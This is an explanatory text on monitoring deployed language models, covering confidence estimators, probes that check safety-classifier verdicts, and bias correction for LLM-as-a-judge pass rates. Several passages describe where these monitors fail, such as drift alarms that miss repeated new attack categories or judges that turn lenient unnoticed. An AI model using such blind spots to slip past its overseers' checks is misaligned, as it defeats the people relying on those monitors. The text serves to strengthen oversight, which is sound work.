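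A language model provides more kinds of uncertainty estimate than a conventional classifier. An operator can ask it how sure it is, run it several times and compare the answers, or examine its activations, the numbers the network computes internally while it produces an answer. These signals can help find individual wrong answers. But like a monitor that averages a classifier's confidence, one that averages these signals works only if the relation between the signals and correctness stays the same.

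### Four kinds of uncertainty estimate

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a question *x* is the product over its *T* tokens:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Multiplying token probabilities makes long answers look doubtful merely because they are long. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.60 and a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.006. Operators can average the token probabilities instead, but tokens differ in importance. In "The fee is €5", only the "5" can really be wrong, and the predictable words around it can keep the average high even when the "5" has a low probability.

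Stated confidence is easier to obtain because the operator only has to ask for it. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) includes the model's earlier answer and ten confidence phrases to choose from, ranging from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%).

Another estimate uses agreement between repeated answers. Suppose a chatbot is asked ten times what the fee for foreign withdrawals is. Four answers read "The fee is €5", three "You pay five euros" and three "The fee is €10". The first two wordings mean the same thing, so the operator can group the answers by meaning, usually with the help of another language model, and calculate the entropy of the groups' shares. This gives 0.88 bits. Treating the three wordings as separate answers would give 1.57 bits and exaggerate the model's uncertainty. The method requires ten runs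 per question, and it detects only inconsistency. If the bank raised the fee to €6 yesterday and the chatbot still relies on the old price list, all ten answers may agree on €5.

Finally, an operator can train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations. The operator collects answers labeled correct or incorrect and records the activations at a fixed point in each, such as the last token. The probe learns which patterns accompany correct answers and then estimates the probability that a new answer is correct. Probes require access to the model's internals, which an operator who rents a model through an online service usually lacks.

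### A benchmark for reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer, so a single response can run to thousands of tokens. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) tested more than ten estimators on six such models with 4 to 33 billion parameters. The questions covered mathematics, finance, medicine, law and general reasoning. After the researchers excluded failures such as empty or endlessly repeating outputs, 347,496 responses remained.

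They trained the estimators on responses to 10,000 questions from ten datasets and tested them on responses to about 52,000 questions from six other datasets. They left out agreement between repeated answers because generating several long responses to every question would have taken too much computation. The table shows some of the results, averaged over datasets and models. The last column shows the share of wrong answers that each estimator classified as wrong.

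| Estimator | AUROC | ECE | Wrong answers identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.603 | 0.279 | 14% |
| Token probabilities, summarized for each step | 0.639 | 0.178 | 42% |
| Activations, one step at a time | 0.598 | 0.197 | 39% |
| Activations, all steps in sequence | 0.653 | 0.165 | 45% |
| Activations, steps linked in a graph | 0.659 | 0.154 | 45% |
| Separate model that reads the full text | 0.672 | 0.160 | 29% |
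| The same, with a layer that represents the steps | 0.670 | 0.148 | 28% |

No estimator came first in both ranking and calibration. But the text reader with the extra layer had the best calibration and was only 0.002 behind in AUROC, while scores varied by about 0.03 from one reasoning model to another. It would also have come first on the weighted score that Khanmohammadi and colleagues used to tune the estimators. Their figures therefore hardly support their description of a persistent trade-off between ranking and calibration.

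A bigger problem is that every estimator was weak. With an AUROC of 0.67, a wrong answer gets higher confidence than a correct one about a third of the time. Ranking was slightly better in the simulation by Yona and colleagues, but filtering out most errors still meant discarding half of the correct answers. Stated confidence was an especially poor warning, missing 86% of the wrong answers.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues suspect that the activations, which they summarized once per step, contain too little information, because complex estimators did no better than simple ones. Another possible explanation is that the test questions came from different datasets than the training questions. On one set of medical exam questions, nearly all the estimators were badly calibrated. Testing a monitor under such a shift is realistic, but an operator who can label answers from its own traffic might get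 better results.

### Rewording the prompt

An operator can change a model's stated confidence by editing the prompt. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) measured this on four sets of factual questions, using a robustness score that is higher when stated confidence changes less. The average score was 0.986 when the researchers reworded the request for an answer and 0.913 when they reworded the request for a confidence estimate. Models with up to 32 billion parameters were less stable, especially when they had to choose from a list of phrases.

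*Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for confidence scores between 0 and 1 using two equivalent requests, one to rate their confidence and the other to accompany their answer with a confidence score. Over 100 questions, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88, which the researchers consider reasonably stable.

This is less reassuring for a monitor, because correlation doesn't measure changes in the overall level of the scores. If the new wording lowered every score by 0.1, the correlation would still be 1, but average confidence would fall by the same amount. An operator who edits the prompt should therefore run a fixed set of questions with both wordings and reset the monitor's baseline if the averages differ.

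A probe might avoid the problem. Experiments in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) indicate that a model stores information about its confidence before it states a number. If rewording affects only how the model expresses that information, a probe of the stored information would give the same result regardless of wording. The experiments did not include small paraphrases, so this remains untested.

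### Checking each verdict of a safety classifier

Probes do much better when the output is a single verdict and the training labels come from similar traffic. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, applied probes to safety classifiers, the kind of guard model described earlier. Here the classifiers label a user's prompt and the chatbot's response together as "safe" or "unsafe". A bank that uses such a classifier may have a different policy from the one the classifier's developers had in mind. The probes estimate how often the verdicts agree with the bank's policy.

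The method trains one probe for "safe" verdicts and another for "unsafe" ones. A wrong "safe" verdict lets harmful content through and a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks harmless content, so the two mistakes may produce different patterns in the activations. Each probe produces a calibrated score *S*, the estimated probability that the verdict is right. If the score is below 0.5, the system reverses the verdict.

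To turn these scores into an indicator, let *Y* be the verdict, and let *A* be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the scores are calibrated on current traffic for each verdict *y*, so that P(A = 1 | S, Y = y) = S. Averaging both sides over all cases with that verdict gives

$$\mathbb{E}[S \mid Y=y] = P(A=1 \mid Y=y)$$

The average score for each type of verdict therefore equals the share of those verdicts that are right. CBPE uses the same reasoning, applied here to each type separately. If 900 "safe" verdicts average 0.95 and 100 "unsafe" verdicts average 0.80, the monitor estimates that the classifier let through 45 harmful responses and blocked 20 harmless ones. If the system reverses a verdict with a score of 0.3, the monitor gives the new verdict a 0.7 probability of being right.

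Calibrating each verdict separately is a form of class-wise calibration, so it should correct errors that a shared calibration would hide. In Sandoval and Topcu's experiments, however, nearly all the benefit came from training separate probes. With separate probes already in place, calibrating each verdict separately changed average accuracy by less than 0.03 points.

Tests of the method covered three classifiers and two datasets. GPT-5-Nano, a small language model, applied the policy, and its verdicts were treated as correct for training. The table shows how often the classifiers' verdicts agreed with GPT-5-Nano and with human labels, before and after the system reversed doubtful verdicts.

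| Dataset and classifier | Agreement with GPT-5-Nano | Agreement with human labels | Missed harmful cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama Guard 3 | 86.4% → 92.6% | 89.2% → 92.2% | 70% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, WildGuard | 90.6% → 93.2% | 91.7% → 92.3% | 38% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Beaver | 78.7% → 92.0% | 81.3% → 91.6% | 81% |
| WildGuardMix, Llama Guard 3 | 92.3% → 94.3% | 95.0% → 94.6% | 35% |
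| WildGuardMix, WildGuard | 93.2% → 94.5% | 98.7% → 95.7% | 29% |
| WildGuardMix, Beaver | 89.8% → 93.3% | 90.3% → 93.8% | 55% |

Agreement with GPT-5-Nano rose in all six tests, but agreement with the human labels fell in two of them. GPT-5-Nano agreed with the human labels on only about 92% of the first dataset and 93% of the second, and the probes learned its labels, including the wrong ones. WildGuard's starting figure of 98.7% is probably also inflated, because WildGuard had trained on many of those cases.

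The activations contained information that the classifiers' confidence did not. On the first dataset, the probes caught 70% of the harmful cases that Llama Guard 3 missed, but this fell to 22% when Sandoval and Topcu gave them only the confidence score. The classifiers had confidently labeled many harmful responses "safe", so a monitor based on confidence had little chance of finding them.

### Drift alarms and the calibration caveat

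To detect drift, the monitor counts how many scores fall below 0.5 and below 0.95, separately for each verdict, and raises an alarm when a count rises persistently. Sandoval and Topcu tested this on Llama Guard 3 by adding a growing number of attacks from a category the probes had not been trained on, until these attacks made up 30% of the traffic. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the share had reached 11.5%. By then, about 7,300 cases had passed since the attacks began, and roughly 420 of them were from the new category.

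The monitor also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 streams without drift, each 19,000 cases long. At that rate, a chatbot with 100,000 conversations a day would have a false alarm on more than half of days. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on scores also detected all 100 attacks, slightly later, at a typical share of 13.4%, but raised no false alarms. The probes' main advantage is therefore in correcting verdicts.

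Sandoval and Topcu's identity requires scores that are calibrated on current traffic, and drift can destroy that calibration. Between refits of the probes, calibration is an assumption. They acknowledge that "the identity certifies the estimator within calibration, not through drift". Suppose the share of correct "safe" verdicts falls from 95% to 85%, but the average score falls only to 0.93. The drop may be enough to trigger an alarm, but the monitor will estimate 63 missed harmful responses among 900 such verdicts when there are 135. A change that doesn't affect the counts won't trigger an alarm.

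An alarm therefore leads to an audit, in which the operator labels 300 cases, refits the probes and checks them on another 300. If the check fails, the operator repeats the audit up to three times. This succeeded in 79 of 100 simulated attacks and took a median of 600 labels. That count overstates how well the audits worked, because the check allowed the share of harmful cases caught to fall by up to five percentage points, and with 300 labels that share has a standard error of 3 to 7 points. In 35 of the 79 successful audits, the refitted probes caught no larger a share of harmful cases than the old ones.

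After each repair, the monitor treats the new mix of traffic as normal, which was another weakness when attacks were repeated. In two of five attack sequences, it eventually failed to raise an alarm for a new category, so nobody collected the labels that would have shown whether the attack did harm.

### When the judge is a model

GPT-5-Nano was the judge in those tests. Companies that monitor their products with a judge often use the share of answers it passes as a measure of quality. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. If 80% of the chatbot's answers are good, the judge passes 76% of all answers (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2).

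Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general relation. If θ is the true share of good answers, *q₁* the share of good answers that the judge passes and *q₀* the share of bad answers that it rejects, the expected pass rate is

$$p = \theta\,q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

With this judge, the pass rate understates the share of good answers when that share is above two thirds and overstates it when it is below. The judge also makes changes in quality look smaller. If the share of good answers falls by 30 points, from 80% to 50%, the pass rate falls by only 21 points, from 76% to 55%.

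If the error rates are known, solving for θ removes the bias:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Here the formula gives (0.76 − 0.20)/0.70, or 80%. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, and the earlier correction for reviewers who mislabel a fixed share of cases is the same formula with equal error rates. The denominator, Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction assumes a judge better than random guessing.

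The correction fails when the error rates change and the operator keeps using the old ones. The table shows four situations with the same chatbot and judge.

| What happened | True quality | Bad answers passed | Pass rate | Corrected with the old rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 20% | 76% | 80% |
| The judge passes more bad answers | 80% | 40% | 80% | 86% |
| The answers improve | 86% | 20% | 80% | 86% |
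| The answers get worse and the judge passes more bad ones | 72% | 40% | 76% | 80% |

In the second row, quality has not changed, but the pass rate has risen by four points and the corrected figure by almost six. The pass rate cannot distinguish this from a real improvement. In the last row, quality has dropped by eight points and neither figure has moved. The correction makes the false improvement larger because it divides by *J*. If the share of bad answers that the judge passes rises by Δ, the error in the corrected figure is

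$$\hat\theta - \theta = \frac{(1-\theta)\,\Delta}{J}$$

With *J* at 0.7, this is 0.2 × 0.2/0.7, or 5.7 points. With a weaker judge whose *J* was 0.3, it would be 13.

Even if the judge's error rates are stable, correcting for them takes many human labels. Suppose people label 100 good and 100 bad answers to measure those rates, and the judge then scores an unlimited number of new answers. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.6 points. Having people label a random sample of 200 answers, without using the judge, would give a standard error of 2.8 points. A more accurate judge could do better than the random sample. This judge saves labels only if the operator reuses its measured error rates in later weeks, when the true rates may have drifted.

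### Why error rates change

Lee and colleagues write that their correction stays unbiased when the test data differ from the data used to measure the judge. Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that this requires the judge's decision to depend only on whether an answer is good or bad, and not, for example, on which model wrote it. A change in the proportion of good answers then does not bias the correction. The condition fails if the chatbot's bad answers used to be off-topic and are now fluent and subtly false, because the unchanged judge will pass more of them.

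Fiedler compared two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but with Mistral Large as the judge, its raw pass rate was 12.7 points lower than Qwen's. Correcting both models' pass rates with the same judge error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. The judge had a *J* of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it barely distinguished Gemma's good answers from its bad ones. An operator who replaces one model with another and keeps the old correction risks the same kind of error.

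The correction from *PPI++*, which uses human labels for each model's own answers, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points. Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each model before trusting any corrected comparison, but this check does not guarantee a correct result. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically equal and their values of *J* did not clearly differ, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

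*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labeled pairs of comments to correct a model's judgments about 65,704 pairs. The paper states that this correction assumes the same error rates throughout.

### Finding out that the judge has changed

Li has the judge rescore a fixed set of human-labeled answers, which can reveal a change in the judge if the checks are frequent enough. With 200 labeled answers and one rescoring for every five new cases, the monitor misattributed a simulated change in the judge to the product in none of 60 runs. With 50 labeled answers and one rescoring for every 20 cases, it did so in 48 of 60. The simulated change made the judge stricter, which lowered the product's scores, and the main monitor responded to the drop before the rescored answers provided enough evidence that the judge had changed.

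Li's main monitor responds only to falling scores, so it cannot detect when a judge becomes more lenient. Only rescoring the fixed set of answers protects against this. Because that set never changes, rescoring it cannot show whether new bad answers have become harder to recognize. People have to label new answers to find that out.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a process at Netflix. Language models write short explanations of why the service recommends a title, and language-model judges check hundreds of thousands of these explanations a week. People label about 300 a week. When the judges' agreement with the human labels falls too far, the system revises the judges' instructions, subject to human review.

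Kong and colleagues also suggest that a lasting fall in the share of explanations that pass at the first attempt indicates a fault in the model that writes them, not in the judge. That inference is unsafe without the human labels. If the judge in the example above passed 80% of good answers instead of 90%, the pass rate would fall from 76% to 68% even if the quality of the answers stayed the same.

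### The case for and against

These monitors can check hundreds of thousands of explanations a week, far more than people could read. At the prices Li reports, a strong judge could score 100,000 answers for about $156, and a cheap one could do it for about $20. The signals are available before an answer reaches a customer, so an operator can withhold or correct it, whereas a monthly audit would come too late. Activations can also reveal mistakes that a classifier makes with high confidence.

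Critics reply that the signals fail on the same answers. A chatbot that has learned a false claim will give it a high token probability, state it confidently and repeat it if asked ten times, and a judge trained on similar text may mark it correct too. Li simulated a fall in quality on a single topic, where the cheap judge overrated the bad answers. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild fall, even when the strong judge checked 30% of the answers, but separate monitors for each topic could detect it.

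The evidence in favor also depends partly on GPT-5-Nano's judgments. The model graded the open-ended answers in the reasoning benchmark and supplied the policy verdicts for the safety classifiers. An estimator that scores well in these tests has learned to predict GPT-5-Nano's judgments, which are not always correct.

Both sides can accept a combination of automatic signals and random human audits. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly the audits reveal a change in the judge. If 80% of answers are good, a weekly random sample of 300 contains about 60 bad ones, and the operator would notice within a week if the judge passed 24 of them instead of the usual 12. If 95% are good, the sample contains only about 15 bad answers. The same change would make the judge pass six instead of three, but an unchanged judge would pass six or more in about one week in 16. The better the chatbot, the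 longer it takes to notice that its judge has become too lenient. The operator can add known bad answers to the sample, as Netflix does in its test set, but those show only how the judge handles mistakes that people have already found.
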